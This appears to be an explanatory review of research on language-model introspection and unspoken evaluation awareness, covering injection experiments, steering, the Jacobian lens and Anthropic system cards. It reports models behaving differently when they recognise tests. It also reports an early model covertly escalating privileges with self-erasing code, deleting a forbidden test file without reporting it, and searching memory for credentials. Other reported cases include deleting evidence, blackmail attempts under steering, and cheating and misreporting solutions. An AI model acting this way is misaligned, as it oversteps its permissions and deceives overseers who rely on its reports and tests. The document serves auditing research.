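*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell where a concept was injected. The model reads ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with a label or "none". The researchers score only the first word of the answer, so the model can't infer the injection from its own reply.

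The table gives results in percent for labels 0 to 9 in order. Guessing among the ten positions would score 10%.

| Model | Right position, concept injected | Right position, random direction injected | Right position, concept word typed in | False alarms on unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 6.7 |

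Neither a general tendency to say "yes" nor a push towards the injected word can produce the right position. The low scores for typed-in words also make it unlikely that the models were just picking out a word that didn't fit the list. But reliability depends heavily on the labels. When Zou and colleagues shuffled the digits, Llama's false-alarm rate rose to 86.7%.

The random directions were as long as the concept directions, but the models reported them no more often than they reported an injection when there was none. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. However, they had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials and did not screen the random directions. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that directions of equal length can also disrupt a model to different degrees. The injections were three to six times as long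 as the original activations and were made in the first few layers, where they may have largely overwritten the word.

The mechanism resembles the one in Macar and colleagues' study, although Zou and colleagues used different tools. They examined attention heads, the components that move information between words. A set of 32 heads affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two later "router" heads affect which position it reports. The researchers copied the 32 heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the injection position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the other position in 3% to 5%.

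In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how much ability a model needs to correctly report where its internal state was changed. They altered OLMo 3 32B's internal state at one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model scored 89.6%. Even before the model had any training, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

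The network's structure therefore carries a trace of the injection forward even before the model has learned anything. The model may only have to learn to read that trace, which is much easier than inspecting its own reasoning. However, Rubin and colleagues do not show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. They also tested the model's own answers only on trials with an injection, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 89.6%.

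Rubin and colleagues' results weaken the case that models can detect only meaningful concepts. With injections at layer 6, the model located 32.6% of random directions and 42.8% of concepts. This may differ from Zou and colleagues' result because Rubin and colleagues altered whole sentences, did not screen their concepts and did not allow "none" as an answer. Position tests thus answer the objection about saying "yes" but do not settle the dispute about anomaly detection. They also don't address the objection about content, because they don't require the model to identify the injected concept.

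### What a detection rate means for ordinary self-reports

A detection rate is directly useful to an auditor who suspects that someone is altering a model's activations as it runs. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the developer is steering the travel assistant towards Alder hotels. If the assistant detects 39% of such changes and never raises a false alarm, a "yes" confirms the steering, but a "no" lowers the chance only from 50% to 38%. The rate also matters to auditors who use steering themselves, because the model may detect the change and behave differently.

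If training gave the assistant its preference for Alder, there may be no unusual state to detect. The preference is part of its weights and affects its answers to hotel requests every day, so the resulting activations are normal for that model. A mechanism that responds to departures from normal could work perfectly and never detect the preference. A low detection rate also doesn't show that the assistant can't describe the preference, because the models Plunkett and colleagues trained could partly report their planted preferences without any injection.

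Most of these experiments also tell the model what kind of change to expect. Without that explanation, the model's answers are much less informative. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 replies after an injection suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

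In one experiment closer to ordinary use, Lindsey prefilled the assistant's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the prefilled word. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect, so the answer depended partly on the model's earlier internal state. But when the model accepted the word, it also made up a reason for having thought of bread, so even a self-report that depends on a real internal state can include a false explanation.

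## Applying the comparison to models in which nothing was planted

An ordinary released model has no known answer to check findings against. If its transcripts look harmless but an internal tool suggests that the model recognised a test or concealed something, researchers can only compare the two kinds of evidence with each other. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer, because both methods can make the same mistake.

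Researchers can make the check stricter by intervening on the model. Suppose an internal signal suggests that a model recognises tests without saying so. If that recognition improves its behaviour, suppressing the signal should make the model behave worse. To test this, researchers steer the model away from the signal and count its harmful actions. As a control, they repeat the run, steering by the same amount in an unrelated direction.

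### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic did this in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the technical report published with the model. The signal came from comparing SAE features at two stages of training. Four features had become more active on honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. One of the four was labelled "fake or suspicious content". The finished model mentioned being tested in over 80% of its replies to 100 such prompts, and it never misbehaved.

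The researchers suppressed 14 directions, each in a separate run. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of sentences that described the same situation as fictional or real, or as a test or a conversation. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, on 8–9% of prompts at most and usually on 5% or fewer. None of ten random SAE features made it misbehave when suppressed. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts without any steering.

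In one scenario, company emails revealed that a compliance scan would expose the model's misconduct. The model normally refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so, but Anthropic notes that the steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning.

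Given the results with random features, general disruption probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But the random features are not a close match, because the researchers gave them the same length as the other SAE features but not the sentence-pair directions, and because a random feature may have nothing to do with the prompts. A feature for office email would have been a stricter control. Anthropic also can't rule out that some of its directions mix test recognition with ethics.

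Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" might simply make a model more gullible. In another 50 audit scenarios, the extra misbehaviour was going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, which a gullible model would also do. The effect varied by test, with steering producing one or a few harmful actions on 50 research-sabotage prompts and none in a test about financial crime.

Evidence from unsteered runs was weaker. The researchers took 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The features predicted which of these were harmful only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that test recognition partly explains the good behaviour. It says this doesn't have to involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles.

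Output probabilities alone gave a similar hint. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model's next-word scores and those of an older model:

amplified = new + *α* × (new − older)

With *α* = 1, the amplified model sometimes objected that a scenario seemed designed to pressure it, when the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had treated the same scenario as routine work. The amplification requires both models' scores but no activations.

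### Which internal contents a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which of a model's internal contents it can put into words. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the activations *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t* would alter the final layer's activations at that position and later ones:

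*J_ℓ* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by *J_ℓ* and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens skips the multiplication. Because of the averaging, a word ranks highly if the activation would tend to make the model say it in many contexts, even if the model won't say it in this one.

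The researchers use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these word directions. They split the directions for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of a typical concept direction's variance. They then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped one concept for another. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

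Much of the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also broke lines of text at the right width while no line length appeared in the lens. When asked for the length, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but didn't move the breaks in the line-breaking task.

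Asking a question can therefore put information into a reportable form that it didn't have before. The model answered correctly about line length, but its answer came from a different representation than the one that controlled its line breaks. An auditor who asks about a habit may have the same problem. If the habit runs automatically, the lens may miss it too, and Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. The lens can also show only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words.

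Prefilling can also hide a reaction. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then forced its reply to begin with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the forced choice. An auditor who read only those replies would have got the model's preference wrong, but could have learned it by asking without the prefill.

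### Removing the signs of a test from a blackmail scenario

In the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a well-known test in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". They removed the directions for 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional" and sampled 30 replies to each of six versions of the scenario.

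The share of replies in which the model's reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the other replies, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

The transcripts had already shown that the model often recognised this test. The intervention added an estimate of how much this recognition mattered. The estimate is rough, because six versions of one story are a small sample and the researchers chose the tokens from those same six prompts. They compared runs with and without the removal, but it would have been more informative to compare the removal with that of 28 equally active words unrelated to testing.

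### When the transcript and the internal tools disagree

In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured unspoken recognition of being tested across its automated audits. It first excluded scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then applied an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, to the activations from just before each reply. A language model judged whether the descriptions showed that Mythos Preview took the situation for a test.

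The tool or the text showed recognition in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, only the tool showed recognition in 6.5% of turns, only the text did in 0.8%, and both did in 0.3%. So the tool missed most of the turns in which the model openly said it was being tested. Some of those may be among the ambiguous readings, and the model may sometimes have realised only partway through its reply.

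These figures allow a rough estimate of what both methods missed. The tool flagged 6.8% of turns, the text 1.1%, and both 0.3%. If the methods missed cases independently and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 6.8 × 1.1 / 0.3 ≈ 25%. This estimate is unreliable because neither assumption is safe and the overlap is tiny, but the true rate could still exceed the 7.6% of turns flagged by at least one method.

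Data from real use can stand in for the decoy models of earlier experiments. The verbalizer indicated test recognition in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from Anthropic's internal coding sessions. This is good evidence that the tool doesn't report test recognition indiscriminately. Anthropic warns that the rate might be higher in real conversations with higher stakes, which would resemble the audits more closely.

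A second internal tool, a direction computed from prompts with and without a test framing, agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Without an answer key, it is hard to know which to trust. Gurnee and colleagues had this problem when they gave an auditing agent the Jacobian lens and scored the agent on 18 claims about Claude Opus 4.6, because the reference answers came from earlier work with a verbalizer. One reference answer was that the model had represented a user as Russian before the first Russian cue, the word "vodka". The agent lost marks for finding no sign of this in the lens, but it may have been right.

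Anthropic also repeated the suppression test on an early version of Mythos Preview, with a better control. This time it also built the control directions from sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Suppressing test recognition moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with users' harmful requests. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

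### Signs of concealment

A few transcripts from early versions of Mythos Preview involve a cover-up. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it added code to a configuration file that would run with higher privileges and then erase itself. It wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. As it ran the cleanup commands, a feature for strategic manipulation was active, and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". The model had called its own plan "sneaky", so a careful reader would have been suspicious without these internal readings, which mainly cast doubt on the reason it gave.

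In another case, Anthropic told the model not to modify test files, but the model deleted one and didn't mention this in its report. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading on about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. That may be right, but the mentions of grading could also have come from the instructions, which said that most of the reward came from making failing tests pass. The tools that Li and colleagues tested likewise mostly recovered their input. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

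Steering can also give misleading results if researchers try only one direction. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, as expected if the feature promotes it. But amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model classified the action as dangerous and refused. A researcher who had tried only amplification would have concluded that the feature prevents such behaviour.

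### Newer models and a test by an outsider

Unspoken recognition of tests has continued in later 2026 models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of test recognition and reasoning about grading, which the model does not always state. Digital Applied (2026), a blog summarising the Mythos 5 card, puts the rate of hidden awareness of grading at about 24% in training episodes from risky coding environments. It adds that this awareness changed how the model presented its work rather than the code itself.

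A judge model thought the internal readings connected test recognition to something the audited model chose to do in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The 43% isn't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns. The judge infers this causal connection from readings rather than from an intervention. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how far recognition changes the model's behaviour.

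In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outsider, measured one such effect using only queries. The study tested Claude Fable 5.2, which shares a system card with Mythos 5.2, on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

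This is a large effect, though peralice calls the work tentative and it covers one task. The added line may also work as a hint to behave well. The experiment tells the model about a test, and a model that only suspects one may behave differently. Even so, the experiment directly measures a change in behaviour, which the 43% does not.

Fable 5.2 at first seemed so honest that peralice suspected the graders had wrongly marked its solutions as cheating. Comparing the model's explanation with its code was enough to show that it had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in the code.

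### What outside evaluators can check

All the internal findings in this section come from Anthropic's research on its own models. Outsiders can apply the Jacobian lens to open models, but seldom to closed ones. Fortune (2025) cites Anthropic and two outside organisations on Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests, which was often obvious from its replies. Eleos AI Research's independent assessment of Mythos Preview mainly examined how the model talks about itself. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how transparent and verifiable the document was, but did not test the models.

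METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested some of these models directly. Anthropic reports that METR's findings on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were consistent with its own. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on capabilities among the contents of the Mythos 5.2 card. How much such agreement adds depends on what access each side had. If both rely on transcripts, a model that recognises tests could mislead both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

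If an outsider with only query access catches a model cheating, others with the same access can repeat the test, and it matters little how the model interpreted the situation. If she finds no cheating, the result may hold only when the model detects signs of a test, and she can't read its activations to check whether it did.

She can still make her prompts look more like real use and see whether the behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's internals to check whether such edits work. They compared original and more realistic versions of 11 sets of test prompts for Opus 4.6. The realistic versions lowered the lens's score for test recognition on all 11 sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.
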